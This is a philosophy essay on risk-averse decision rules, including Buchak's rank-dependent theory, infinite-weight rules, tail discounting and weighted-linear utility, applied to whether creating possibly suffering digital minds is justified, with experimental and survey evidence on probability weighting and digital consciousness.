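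The slope at certainty matters when the alternative to creating is safe, but not when similar suffering may happen anyway. Suppose other people are building digital minds, so that digital suffering of the same kind already has a 30% chance of happening, and our creating some would raise that chance by one in a million. The relevant slope is then the one at *p* = 0.7. It is 1.67 for the two-piece function, 1.47 for the power function, 1.28 for the exponential, 1.03 for the odds function and 0.64 for the root function, which reverses their order at certainty. The break-even ratios run from about 271,000 (power) to 425,000 (root), compared with 700,000 for expected utility. The person with the root function, who was by far the most cautious when the alternative was safe, is now the most willing of the five to create. The weights add up to 1, and she puts so much of hers on the very worst futures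 that she has little left for those around the thirtieth percentile.

### Unlimited weight on the worst outcome

Even with the root function, the weight on suffering shrinks towards zero as its probability does, so she will always accept a small enough chance of it. The same goes for power functions, however high the power. Someone whose risk function is *p*^100 and whose severity ratio is 60 creates the mind when the chance of suffering is below about one in 6,050. No single power leads to abstention at every chance of suffering, although for any given chance some power is high enough.

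The traditional approach is maximin, the limit of the power functions as *k* grows. Buchak notes that her formula yields it exactly if the risk function is 0 for every probability below 1 and 1 at certainty. The drawback is that only the worst outcome counts. A maximin chooser is indifferent between two projects for creating digital minds that each carry a 1% chance of an outcome worth −60, even if one otherwise yields 1 unit and the other 1,000.

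This indifference violates *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level. The second project dominates the first, so it is hard to see why anyone would choose the first. Stochastic dominance is about the least controversial principle in decision theory. Easwaran mentions Tarsney's suggestion that it may be the only property all reasonable decision theories share.

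Easwaran's generalisation still gives priority to the worst outcome but avoids this problem. He lets the total weight be infinite instead of 1. His examples include *r*(*p*) = −log(1 − *p*) and tan(π*p*/2), which both start at 0 and rise without limit as *p* approaches 1. In our gamble, the logarithmic function gives the flourishing outcome, which has probability 0.99, a weight of only 4.6. The suffering outcome gets the rest, which is infinite, so creating is worth minus infinity. Abstaining is worth 0, on the convention that infinity times 0 is 0. The person therefore abstains, and she would still do so if suffering had a probability of one in a googol and were a billionth as bad as flourishing is good.

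If both gambles' worst outcomes have the same sign, both gambles get the same infinite value and the formula can't rank them. Easwaran's remedy is to shift the utility scale, which changes nothing of substance, so that one gamble's worst outcome is 0. That gamble then has a finite value, while the other's value is positive infinity if its worst outcome is better and negative infinity if it is worse. If the two worst outcomes are equally bad, both values are finite and the rest of each gamble determines the ranking. For the two projects, adding 60 to every utility gives values of 4.6 × 61 and 4.6 × 1,060, so the person prefers the second.

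Functions with infinite total weight also differ in how risk-averse they are. Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a gamble that gives a one-third chance each of 2, *x* and 0. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them when *x* is 1. The indifference point is 0.83 with the logarithmic function and 0.73 with the tangent, so the tangent is more risk-averse on this comparison, although both functions give priority to the worst outcome.

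A third rule, which Easwaran calls leximin, is stricter than either. Under it, no improvement elsewhere can compensate for a higher chance of the worst outcomes. No real-valued risk function can represent this rule, because the function would have to put infinitely more weight on positions near 1 than on those near 0.99, infinitely more on those near 0.99 than on those near 0.98, and so on.

The three rules give the same verdict when abstaining is perfectly safe, but they differ when it isn't. An example is the earlier case, in which creating digital minds has a 5% chance of leading to suffering and abstaining still leaves a 1% chance of it.

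| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Maximin | indifferent, because the worst outcomes are the same |
| Leximin | abstain at any severity ratio |
| Infinite weight, −log(1 − p) | abstain if the severity ratio is above 1.86 |
| Infinite weight, tan(πp/2) | abstain if the severity ratio is above 0.25 |

So a person can give the worst outcome infinite weight and still choose to create, if abstaining only reduces the chance of that outcome and flourishing is good enough. She can even be less cautious than someone whose weights are all finite. In this example, anyone with a power function and a *k* above about 10.4 has a break-even ratio below 1.86. As *k* grows, the ratio falls towards 0, and the value such a person assigns to a gamble approaches the value of its worst outcome, as under maximin. But her choices between gambles with the same worst outcome approach those of leximin.

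Someone might also give unlimited weight to the best outcome. Easwaran shows that a function such as tan π(*p* − ½), which goes to infinity in both directions, can't rank two gambles when one has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome. Creating digital minds and safely abstaining differ in this way, so this person would have no verdict.

Easwaran's rule fails two of the axioms from which Buchak derives REU. One of them, Small Event Continuity, requires that if a person prefers one gamble to another, the world can be divided into finitely many events so unlikely that changing the result in any one of them, to anything at all, leaves the preference as it was. So someone who prefers certain flourishing to abstaining must accept some small enough chance of suffering. The infinitely cautious person accepts none. Whether she is unreasonable depends on whether we accept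 this axiom, and I don't think the formalism can settle that. Maximin and leximin fail the same two axioms and, in Easwaran's slightly strengthened versions, two more that make the size of utility differences matter. Maximin also fails another two, which concern dominance.

Easwaran points out that for any one comparison of finite gambles, cutting the risk function off at some large finite value produces the same preference for the same reason. In the digital minds gamble, only *r*(0.99) and *r*(1) matter. If *r*(0.99) keeps its logarithmic value of 4.6 and *r*(1) is finite instead of infinite, a person will abstain at a severity ratio of 60 as long as *r*(1) is above 4.7. If suffering is only a thousandth as bad as flourishing is good, *r*(1) has to be above about 4,610. Rescaling then turns the capped function into an ordinary one that runs from 0 to 1.

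### Ignoring very small probabilities

The opposite approach is to ignore a remote catastrophe by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Nicolaus and Daniel Bernoulli, d'Alembert, Buffon and Borel, and lists Jordan, Smith and Monton among its recent defenders.

Its appeal comes from dissatisfaction with fanaticism. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls a decision theory fanatical if it always ranks some tiny chance of a large enough good above a sure but smaller good, and says that common sense requires something more moderate. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, adds a negative version, which is the one relevant to digital minds. A negative fanatic would accept a very bad outcome for certain to avoid a minuscule risk of an astronomically bad one, even if the risky option would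 almost certainly turn out very well. Expected utility has this consequence if there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be. So does REU with any of the functions in the first table, since each has a finite break-even ratio at every probability. Easwaran's infinitely cautious person would make the same choice even if the worse outcome were not astronomically bad.

Suppose someone ignores any chance below one in 100,000. If suffering has a probability of one in a million, she creates no matter how severe it would be. At one in 50,000 she no longer ignores it, and a severity ratio of 60 trillion makes her abstain. We can express a version of this as a risk function that reaches 1 at *p* = 0.99999 and stays there. Its slope at certainty is 0, so it can't be convex overall, but it can be convex up to that point. A person whose risk function passes through (½, ⅙) like the others could therefore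 be much more cautious than an expected-utility maximiser about a 1% chance of catastrophe, yet unmoved by a chance of one in a million.

If we ignore each outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, the verdict depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 1% chance of suffering can be divided into ten thousand slightly different ways of suffering, each with a probability of one in a million, and ignoring each of these would mean ignoring the whole 1%. The flat risk function avoids this by ignoring the worst tail of the gamble (and perhaps the best) as a block, which philosophers call tail discounting.

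But tail discounting has its own problem. Tarsney argues that most practical choices involve small *changes* in probabilities that are not themselves small. A vote slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, and most spending against the risk of human extinction does the same for our chance of survival. He gives two examples in which we can either take a sure gain of 1 or raise the probability of a gain of 1/ε by 2ε, where ε is tiny. In the first, the probability rises from zero. In the second, it rises from just under one half to just over one half. Anyone who finds it fanatical to go for the large gain in the first case will probably feel the same about the second, yet the second involves no small probabilities to ignore.

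The same happens with digital minds. Suppose again that suffering has a 30% chance of happening anyway and that our creating digital minds would add one in a million. A person who ignores the worst one-in-100,000 tail but is otherwise risk-neutral counts the extra one in a million in full, because the tail she ignores lies well within the existing 30%. She abstains if the severity ratio is above about 700,000. In a world that is otherwise safe, she ignores the same addition and creates at any ratio. It would be odd if adding to the risk of astronomical suffering mattered only when others had already created such a risk.

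Tarsney's general result is that no rule can satisfy anti-fanatical intuitions in all such cases without giving up one of three principles: that preferences should not run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. He also reports an argument by Cibinel that ignoring small probabilities can avoid fanaticism only by producing circular preferences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas raise a related difficulty for what they call timid views, on which, past some point, no increase in value can make up for a small loss of probability. They argue that such views tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion, and can make events in remote regions of space and time relevant to a choice that couldn't affect them.

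None of this makes fanaticism attractive. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike it should accept incomplete preferences, so that in some cases they neither prefer the gamble or the safe option nor regard the two as equally good. Someone who followed this advice when facing a one-in-a-billion chance of astronomical suffering might have no preference between creating digital minds and abstaining.

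### Weight by badness instead of rank

All the rules so far attach weight to an outcome's position in the ranking. There is another tradition, called weighted-linear utility theory, which attaches it to how good or bad the outcome is. Clatterbuck describes the contrast in these terms. A person with utility *u* for an outcome gives it a weight *w*(*u*), which is higher for worse outcomes, and the value of a gamble is

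$$WLU = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, w(u_i)\, u_i}{\sum_i p_i\, w(u_i)}$$

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, defend this theory as an account of what is rational. They object that REU violates an axiom called Betweenness, which says that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent between either one and a random choice between them. REU with *p*² violates this axiom in the digital minds gamble. Let the chance of suffering be 1% and the severity ratio 49.25, so that someone with *p*² values creating and abstaining equally, at 0. If she lets a coin decide, she faces a 0.5% chance of suffering, a 50% chance of nothing and a 49.5% chance of flourishing. The weight on suffering falls by about half, from 0.0199 to 0.0100, but the weight on flourishing falls to a quarter, from 0.98 to 0.245. The coin flip is worth −0.25 to her, so she would accept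 a small loss to avoid randomising between two options she regards as equally good.

Under weighted-linear utility the coin flip is worth 0, like the options it mixes. For the simple gamble between creating and abstaining, the theory says to abstain when

$$\frac{S}{B} > \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{w(B)}{w(-S)}$$

The first factor is the expected-utility break-even ratio. The second is a discount that doesn't depend on *q*, so the slope at certainty has no role here. Someone who gives suffering five times the weight of flourishing has a break-even ratio of 19.8 at 1%, the same as with the odds function. The two rules still differ, because the odds function applies the factor of five to the worse of any two outcomes, even in a gamble between 100 and 200 units, while weighted-linear theory applies it to outcomes exactly as bad as that suffering.

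This allows the size of the stakes to affect the verdict. Williamson and Bottomley complain that under both expected utility and REU, risk has to matter in the same way whether we gamble for loose change or for millions. We saw this when *B* and *S* grew together and the verdict did not change. Suppose instead that a person gives every outcome of 0 or better a weight of 1, and an outcome of −*x* a weight of 1 + *x*/60. With flourishing worth 1 and suffering worth −60, suffering has a weight of 2 and creating is worth about −0.21, so she abstains. With flourishing worth 0.01 and suffering worth −0.6, the severity ratio is the same but suffering has a weight of only 1.01, so she creates. Her verdict changes when the stakes reach 65% of their original size. People who think that *astronomical* suffering calls for special caution, beyond what its ratio to the good outcome would justify, can express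 that view in this theory but not in Buchak's.

A weight that keeps rising as outcomes get worse eventually conflicts with stochastic dominance. If we extend the same person's weights down to −600, where the weight is 11, a gamble with a 99% chance of −600 and a 1% chance of −60 is worth about −599.0 to her. If we then improve the −60 to 0, the gamble's value falls to about −599.5, because the improved outcome has less weight and so raises the average less. This happens for any weights that fall as outcomes improve, if outcomes can be bad without limit. If outcomes can't be worse than −60, these particular weights don't conflict with stochastic dominance. But for digital minds somebody would have to say where the floor is, which is hard if there may be misery outside human experience, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

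## How much aversion to risk is reasonable

At a 1% chance of suffering, the person with the root function abstains even if suffering would be only 2.4 times as bad as flourishing would be good. Her risk function is continuous, convex and always rising, so she breaks none of Buchak's formal rules. We might still think no sensible person would choose this way.

### Rational and reasonable attitudes

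Decision theorists sometimes distinguish rationality, which concerns whether a person's preferences are consistent, from reasonableness, which concerns their substance. Buchak holds that a wide range of attitudes to risk are both rational and reasonable, but that some consistent attitudes are unreasonable. On her account, someone who chooses means to her ends has two goals, prudence and venturesomeness. Prudence means making sure the worse scenarios aren't too bad or too likely, and venturesomeness means making sure the better scenarios are very good. No argument shows that one goal matters more, so people may trade them off differently, but they may not neglect either.

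Buchak's example is a choice between careers in music and law. Success as a musician has a utility of 10, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. The chance of succeeding in law is 99%. If the chance of succeeding in music is 10%, she thinks either choice is reasonable. If it is 98%, she thinks choosing law is overly cautious, and if it is 0.1%, she thinks choosing music is overly venturesome.

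Maximin is unreasonable on this view because it gives no weight to venturesomeness. If Easwaran is right that Buchak's formal theory requires a risk function to be continuous and strictly increasing, the theory already excludes maximin. The climate essay requires only that the function never decrease, and it adds, as a weak condition on reasonableness, that moving probability from a bad result to a good one should always make a gamble better. Maximin fails that condition too. But the risk function *p*^1000 passes all these tests, and someone who used it would choose almost exactly as maximin does in most gambles, so excluding it requires a numerical limit on risk aversion.

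### Five times as much for the worse half

Buchak suggests a limit on reasonable risk aversion, which she calls very speculative. She thinks a reasonable person could give the worse half of the possible consequences five times the weight of the better half, but not much more. The better half gets a weight of *r*(½) and the worse half gets 1 − *r*(½), so a ratio of five to one makes *r*(½) equal to ⅙.

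Her example, *p*^2.5, comes close to the limit because it gives the worst half 82% of the weight, nearly five times as much as the best half. The power function in the earlier comparison, with an exponent of about 2.585, is exactly at the limit.

Someone at the limit accepts a coin flip only if she stands to gain more than five times what she could lose, so she would refuse to risk 100 units for an even chance of 490. Buchak agrees that this is far more cautious than most people. She also notes that her figure roughly matches a 1993 finding by Nord on how much extra weight people gave the bottom half of individuals in a hypothetical social choice between medical outcomes. That is weak support, because people may favour the worse-off out of concern for equality rather than caution about their own prospects.

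Buchak doesn't restrict people to power functions. If every reasonable risk function were a power function, the limit would imply that no reasonable person would abstain at a 1% chance of suffering unless the severity ratio were above 38. The exponent of 69 that leads to abstention when suffering is exactly as bad as flourishing is good would be far above the limit. But the five risk-avoidant functions compared earlier have break-even ratios at 1% that run from 59 down to 2.4, and all have *r*(½) = ⅙, so a limit on how we may treat a coin flip can't determine which of them are reasonable.

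The career example is more promising because it involves chances of 98% and 99%. A person chooses a 99% chance of success in law over a 98% chance of success in music only if *r*(0.99) is more than ten times *r*(0.98). A power function meets this condition only if its exponent is above about 227. The person with the root function values music at 6.4 and law at 0.70, so she chooses music by a wide margin. Buchak's judgement about this case is surely right, but it excludes hardly anyone whom the coin-flip limit hadn't already excluded.

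We could also extend the factor of five to every way of dividing the possibilities, so that each unit of probability in the worst 1%, or the worst 10%, counts five times as much as a unit elsewhere. This gives the odds function, whose break-even ratio at 1% is 19.8. Under *p*^2.5, the factor is 4.7 for the worst half but only about 2.5 for the worst 1%. Someone might equally think the factor should grow as disasters become rarer, because rare disasters are easy to neglect. The judgement about halves gives us no reason to prefer one of these extensions over the others.

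### The lowest value at each point

Buchak does say, formally, what the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude is. If *R* is the set of reasonable risk functions, it is the function

$$r'(p) = \min_{r \in R} r(p)$$

which takes, at each probability, the lowest value that any reasonable function has there. She uses it for choices on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk we don't know.

In the digital minds gamble only *r*(1 − *q*) matters, so *r*′ gives the same verdict as whichever function in *R* is lowest at that point. Suppose *R* contains the two-piece, power, exponential and odds functions. At a one-in-a-million chance of suffering, the odds function is the lowest and the break-even ratio is 200,000. If we add the root function, the ratio falls to 37. The verdict therefore depends on whether the root function, which is very steep near probability 1, counts as reasonable, and not on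 how many other functions *R* contains or how rare the root function is among actual people.

Suppose instead that we admit every convex function that respects the limit at one half. Above *p* = ½, their lower bound is the line *p*/3 described earlier. It is a bound and not a minimum because no continuous function follows that line all the way to certainty. A person with this attitude abstains whenever suffering would be at least half as bad as flourishing would be good, however small the chance of suffering, provided it is above zero. This attitude is close to maximin, which Buchak calls unreasonable.

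Buchak tentatively assumes that *r*′ is itself convex, but the lowest of several convex functions often isn't. With the five functions, *r*′ follows the power function up to ½ and the root function after that, and its slope drops from 0.86 to 0.44 at ½. Someone using it would give outcomes just below the median less weight than outcomes just above it, which is the opposite of risk-avoidant. We could replace *r*′ with the highest convex function that never exceeds it, but that function is below ⅙ at ½, which breaks the limit we started from.

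To decide the verdict for small *q*, a limit on risk aversion would have to restrict the risk function's slope at certainty. If no reasonable function had a slope above 5, for example, every reasonable person's break-even ratio would be at least 19 at a 1% chance of suffering, and at least 199,999 at one in a million. Buchak doesn't propose such a limit, and a judgement about coin flips gives no grounds for one.

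### What experiments measure

Economists have estimated risk functions many times, under the name of probability-weighting functions. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, which summarise the decisions of 52,000 people in 69 countries. In most of the studies, participants chose between lotteries with two possible sums of money, or named the sure amount that they thought a lottery was worth. The meta-analysis puts most of the estimates into the terms of a single formula:

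$$r(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

The parameter *γ* measures how sensitive a person is to differences in probability, and *δ* measures how optimistic she is about gains overall. Both are 1 for an expected-utility maximiser. The averages are 0.68 for *γ* and 0.98 for *δ*.

With these values the graph is shaped like an inverted S. It starts above the diagonal, crosses it at about *p* = 0.48 and stays below it until certainty. The average participant therefore gives small chances of the best and worst outcomes more weight than expected utility theory does. Buchak's theory allows such a function, but the function isn't convex, so the average participant isn't risk-avoidant in her sense. The table shows how much weight the function gives to the worst part of a gamble.

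| Worst part of the gamble | Weight under p^2.5 | Weight under the average measured function |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 51% |
| 10% | 23% | 19% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.92% |
| One in a million | 0.00025% | 0.0085% |

Someone with the average function is almost neutral about coin flips, where *p*^2.5 looks extreme, but she is more cautious than someone with *p*^2.5 when the bad outcome is rare. Her break-even severity ratio is about 22 at a 1% chance of suffering, compared with 39 for *p*^2.5, and about 11,800 at a one-in-a-million chance, compared with 400,000.

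The formula also shows how little Buchak's limit controls. At *p* = ½ the sensitivity *γ* cancels out, so the limit sets *δ* at one fifth and leaves *γ* free. If *γ* is 1, the formula again gives the odds function. If *γ* has its measured average, the break-even ratio at 1% is about 4.6.

The bottom rows of the table are extrapolations, though. Imai and colleagues note that experimenters rarely include extreme probabilities, for practical reasons. The formula's curve becomes vertical at certainty whenever *γ* is below 1, so it would be steep near certainty even if nobody had ever tested probabilities in that range.

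One experiment, reported in *Very Low Probabilities in the Loss Domain* (Hajimoladarvish 2017), looked at rare losses directly. Participants first chose between 35 pairs of lotteries, which showed how bad they found losses of different sizes. They then chose between a lottery and a sure loss, and the instructions used a one-in-100,000 chance as an example. The method doesn't assume a particular formula for how people weight probabilities. The losses were imaginary because the experimenter thought it wrong to make people pay real ones. Participants gave most of the probabilities more weight than expected utility would. But more than half gave a 10% chance less weight than expected utility would when the losses were small, and more than half did the same for a 1% chance when the lotteries mixed small and large losses. So people don't always exaggerate rare disasters.

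### Why measurements don't settle the matter

People often choose in ways that they wouldn't defend. Buchak doesn't regard all the documented tendencies as rational. She thinks people are bad at estimating probabilities, and she calls it irrational to choose differently when only the description of a problem changes.

Measured attitudes also depend on how the experimenter asks. In the meta-analysis, estimates of *γ* are about 0.17 lower in studies where participants go down a list of sure amounts than in studies where they choose between two options. Lowering *γ* from 0.68 to 0.51 cuts the break-even ratio at 1% from 22 to 10. Imai and colleagues warn against reading this difference as purely causal, but all the study characteristics they examined together explain only about a fifth of the variation in *γ*. It is unclear which of the two figures would reflect a person's real attitude.

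The inverted S may arise because people find probabilities hard to process, rather than from their attitude to risk. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment that removed the risk from the choices but kept them complicated, and participants showed the same insensitivity. In another, participants saw samples drawn from lotteries whose odds they already knew, and the insensitivity disappeared. If people misweigh probabilities for this reason, they would presumably want to correct the error before making an important decision.

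A risk function fitted to choices about money may also give quite different advice about fully described, or "grand world", outcomes. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) argues that REU properly applies to outcomes of this kind. It restates Allais's gambles in these terms and finds that, on one natural way of doing so, the version of REU in Buchak's book is risk-seeking.

The measurements are still relevant to how much risk aversion is reasonable. Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% probability that a future study will find *γ* below 1. Anyone who proposes a limit on risk aversion near certainty that makes the average participant unreasonable needs a good argument for it.

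### Small stakes and large ones

Rabin's theorem, which Buchak uses against the orthodox account of caution, doesn't have the same absurd consequences for REU, because under REU a person who values money linearly is cautious in proportion to the stakes. Suppose she always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Then *r*(½) must be below about 0.476. If it is 0.47, she will risk $1,000 for an even chance of gaining anything over about $1,130. Even at Buchak's limit, she will risk $1,000 for an even chance of gaining more than $5,000.

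Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2008), in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, constructed a similar trap for theories that reweight probabilities. Lottery A gives a 50% chance of €40 and otherwise nothing. Lottery B moves ten percentage points from each end to a middle prize of €10, so it gives a 40% chance of €40, a 20% chance of €10 and a 40% chance of nothing. B is a little safer and worth €2 less on average. Now vary the chance of €40 in lottery A from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, and suppose the person prefers B every time. If she values money linearly, preferring B in each pair means that

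$$r(p + 0.1) - r(p) \ge 3\,[r(p) - r(p - 0.1)]$$

so each step of her risk function is at least three times the one before. After ten steps *r*(½) can be no more than 1/244, and she would take €100 for certain over an even chance of €24,000. The tripling comes from the ratio of the prizes, and it weakens if her utility for money is curved. The trap fails entirely if €40 is worth no more than twice as much to her as €10.

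Cox and colleagues put these nine choices to 32 people in Magdeburg in 2007 and paid them for one choice picked at random. Of the 30 with usable answers, 13 made choices with implausible consequences of this kind, counting indifference as choosing B. For the eight clearest cases, the published figures imply that *r*(½) is at most one ninth, which is beyond Buchak's limit. These people may be unreasonable, may not value money linearly, or may not be following REU. The sample is small, but one ninth is far below the average of about 0.49 in the meta-analysis, which makes it harder to believe that each person has one stable risk function.

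Armendt (2014), in *On Risk and Rationality*, questions whether one risk function should govern every choice. He compares a gamble between +10 and −10 units of utility with one at the same odds between a billion units and minus a billion, a loss he likens to slow death by torture. REU requires the same risk function for both, and Armendt asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second. He imagines that Ohio makes drivers obey the posted speed limit, while California lets them depart from it by any formula they like, provided they use the same one on every road. California is more lenient, but we would want to know why the formula has to be the same everywhere. Armendt can't find a clear answer in Buchak's axioms, and he leaves the question open.

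If he is right, we can learn even less from choices about coin flips and €40 prizes about how much risk aversion is reasonable for astronomical suffering, since a person could reasonably keep a much steeper function for that. But she would have to change functions gradually as the stakes rise. Suppose she weights a 50% chance at one half when the prize is under 100 units and at one sixth from 100 upwards. A 50% chance of 99 units is then worth 49.5 to her and a 50% chance of 100 is worth 16.7, so improving the prize makes the gamble worse. She avoids this only if the prize has at least tripled by the time her weight has fallen to a third of what it was.

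Armendt also points out that people commonly prefer a sure $490 to an even chance of $1,000, but prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $490. If money has linear utility, the first preference requires *r*(½) to be below 0.49 and the second requires it to be above 0.51. He doesn't claim that this pattern is rational, only that a reference point may legitimately matter. Someone with these preferences might abstain from creating digital minds if she thought of flourishing as a bonus, but create them if she thought of abstaining as a certain loss.

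Armendt also doubts the force of Rabin's theorem, at least for a single person. The theorem assumes that the person would refuse the small bet at a wide range of wealth levels. Armendt says he might refuse it now but would accept it if he had $100,000 more. This objection is less help to economists who want one utility curve for a whole population.

### An example from charitable spending

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by the think tank Rethink Priorities, shows how these choices affect real priorities. It estimates how much good $1,000 would do in several projects, first by expected value and then under risk-averse rules. One rule is Buchak's, applied to eight possible states of the world that differ in whether hens and shrimp suffer immensely and whether humanity's future is lost. Another applies the same kind of weighting to the difference the money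 makes. The table gives the scores as powers of ten, so 3 means about 1,000 units of good and −3 means about 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Buchak's rule, states of the world | Similar rule, difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe, long-term, risky | 5.0 | 4.3 | −5.3 |
| Preventing catastrophe, long-term, conservative | 4.6 | 3.9 | −3.8 |
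| Preventing catastrophe, near-term, risky | 3.2 | 2.3 | −3.3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Under Buchak's rule with moderate aversion, the long-term projects keep their lead, while the near-term risky project drops from just ahead of the hens to well behind them. When the aversion is to making a bad difference, all three catastrophe projects come out worse than doing nothing, because each has some chance of backfiring. The degree of aversion matters too. Under a further rule, which penalises uncertainty about how much good a project is expected to do, the risky long-term project scores 3.7 at the milder setting and −5.1 at the stronger one, while the conservative version moves only from 4.6 to 4.4. The hens score between 2.6 and 3.1 under every rule in the comparison.

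## Uncertainty about the probabilities compared with the choice of risk function

Someone who refuses to create digital minds may be very averse to risk, or she may think suffering is likely. In the two-outcome gamble, these attitudes lead to the same choices, and we can calculate how much risk aversion has the same effect as a given increase in the probability of suffering.

### Trading aversion for pessimism

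The condition for abstaining can be rewritten in terms of the weight on suffering. Abstaining wins when

$$1 - r(1-q) > \frac{B}{B+S}$$

An expected-utility maximiser gives suffering a weight equal to its probability, so she abstains when *q* itself is above *B*/(*B* + *S*). It follows that a person with risk function *r* reaches the same verdict as an expected-utility maximiser who thinks the probability of suffering is 1 − *r*(1 − *q*). If *q* is small and the risk function has a finite slope *s* at certainty, that weight is about *sq*, and the condition becomes

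$$s\,q > \frac{B}{B+S} \quad \text{(approximately)}$$

A person whose risk function has a slope of 2.5 therefore acts like an expected-utility maximiser who thinks suffering is 2.5 times as likely.

Suppose creating a digital mind would be worth 1 if it flourished and −45 if it suffered, and not creating it is worth 0. Ines thinks the chance of suffering is 1%, and her risk function is *p*^2.5. Joel thinks the chance is 2.5%, and he maximises expected utility. She values creating the mind at −0.14 and he values it at −0.15, so both abstain, and their choice alone doesn't show which of them thinks suffering is more likely.

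Ines and Joel would disagree in other cases. If Joel accepted Ines's estimate of 1%, he would value creating at +0.54 and go ahead, while Ines would go ahead only if she believed the chance was below about 0.88%. Or suppose a third person creates digital minds, and Ines and Joel can each buy a ticket that pays 100 units of utility if those minds suffer. Taken on its own, the ticket is worth 2.5 units to Joel. To Ines it is worth 100 × *r*(0.01), or 0.001 units, because suffering is now the event in which she gets the better result.

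### Where the equivalence fails

Multiplying the probability by the slope approximates the weight only when *q* is small. With *p*^2.5, a 20% chance of suffering gets a weight of 43%, which is 2.1 times its probability. A 50% chance gets 82%, or 1.6 times its probability, whereas multiplying by the slope would give 125%. The odds function is an exception if we use odds instead of probabilities, since it multiplies the odds of suffering by five at every value of *q*.

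No single multiple works for the root function, even for tiny probabilities, because its slope at certainty is infinite.

The problem is worse with several outcomes. Suppose a dull future, barely better than nothing, has a 10% chance of happening. If the alternatives are a 1% chance of suffering and an 89% chance of flourishing, *p*^2.5 gives the dull future a weight of 0.228, more than twice its probability. If instead there is a 90% chance of suffering and the dull future is the best possible result, its weight is 0.003. We could still invent a set of probabilities that reproduces the verdict on each gamble, but nobody could believe them all, since an event's likelihood doesn't depend on whether something better might have happened. The same problem arises when abstaining leaves some risk of suffering, because the relevant slope of the risk function is then no longer its slope at certainty.

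### Whether and when digital minds will exist

Since pessimism can lead to the same verdicts as risk aversion, we need to know how firmly anyone can estimate *q*. Most of the evidence concerns the earlier question of whether there will be digital minds at all.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, and asked some of them how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by given dates. Caviola and Saad asked their experts a similar question, but only about digital minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The table gives the median answers.

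| Group | Already exist | Next decade or so | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% (2024) | 25% (by 2034) | 70% |
| US adults | 5% (2024) | 30% (by 2034) | 60% |
| Caviola and Saad's experts | 4.5% (by 2025) | 20% (by 2030) | 65% |

The medians are close, but individual answers vary widely. Among the researchers, the mean answer for 2034 was 34%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Caviola and Saad's groups also disagreed about 2040, with medians of 50.5% among specialists in digital minds, 35% among philosophers and scientists, and 15% among professional forecasters, although there were only seven forecasters.

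People sound more sceptical when they aren't asked for a probability. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers recruited 247 people through two consciousness conferences in 2025 and asked which groups include some conscious members. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 6% chose current AI systems and 39% chose future ones. The question had no option for the undecided, so the 61% who did not choose future systems may include many who were unsure. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), about half of practitioners and about half of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness.

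In *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios*, Caviola and Saad planned to repeat their survey every year. The work from 2026 covers narrower or different questions. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines many indicators of consciousness and finds that the evidence is against today's language models being conscious, but not decisively. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) tries to forecast the number of digital minds, and Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (2026) summarises its projection as hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. That figure can't be used here because the forecast doesn't require a digital mind to have experiences.

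*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected ratings and comments from 272 experts. Their ratings for AI welfare and rights varied widely, and few commented on the topic. One called the creation of such entities "absurdly unlikely", while another thought catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare were reasonably likely in the 2030s.

All this is relevant to how soon the choice might arise, but it is of little help in estimating *q*, the chance that things go terribly *if* we create digital minds.

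### Whether they would fare well

Caviola and Saad's question about collective welfare, described earlier, comes closer. It concerned net welfare "in expectation", on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. If we use the balance after ten years as a proxy for the whole future, we can tell from the answers which side of the expected-utility break-even ratio a person is on. The 20% who expected a negative balance would abstain under any convex risk function, because a risk-avoidant person never creates digital minds when an expected-utility maximiser would refuse. For everyone else, the verdict depends on their risk function and how far above zero they expect the balance to be.

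The answers don't determine *q* and the severity ratio separately, though. Someone who thinks suffering has a 1% chance and would be 50 times as bad as flourishing would be good gets nearly the same expected balance as someone who thinks it has a 10% chance and would be four times as bad. Only that balance matters to an expected-utility maximiser, but with the root function, the first person values creation at about −14 and the second at about −1.7.

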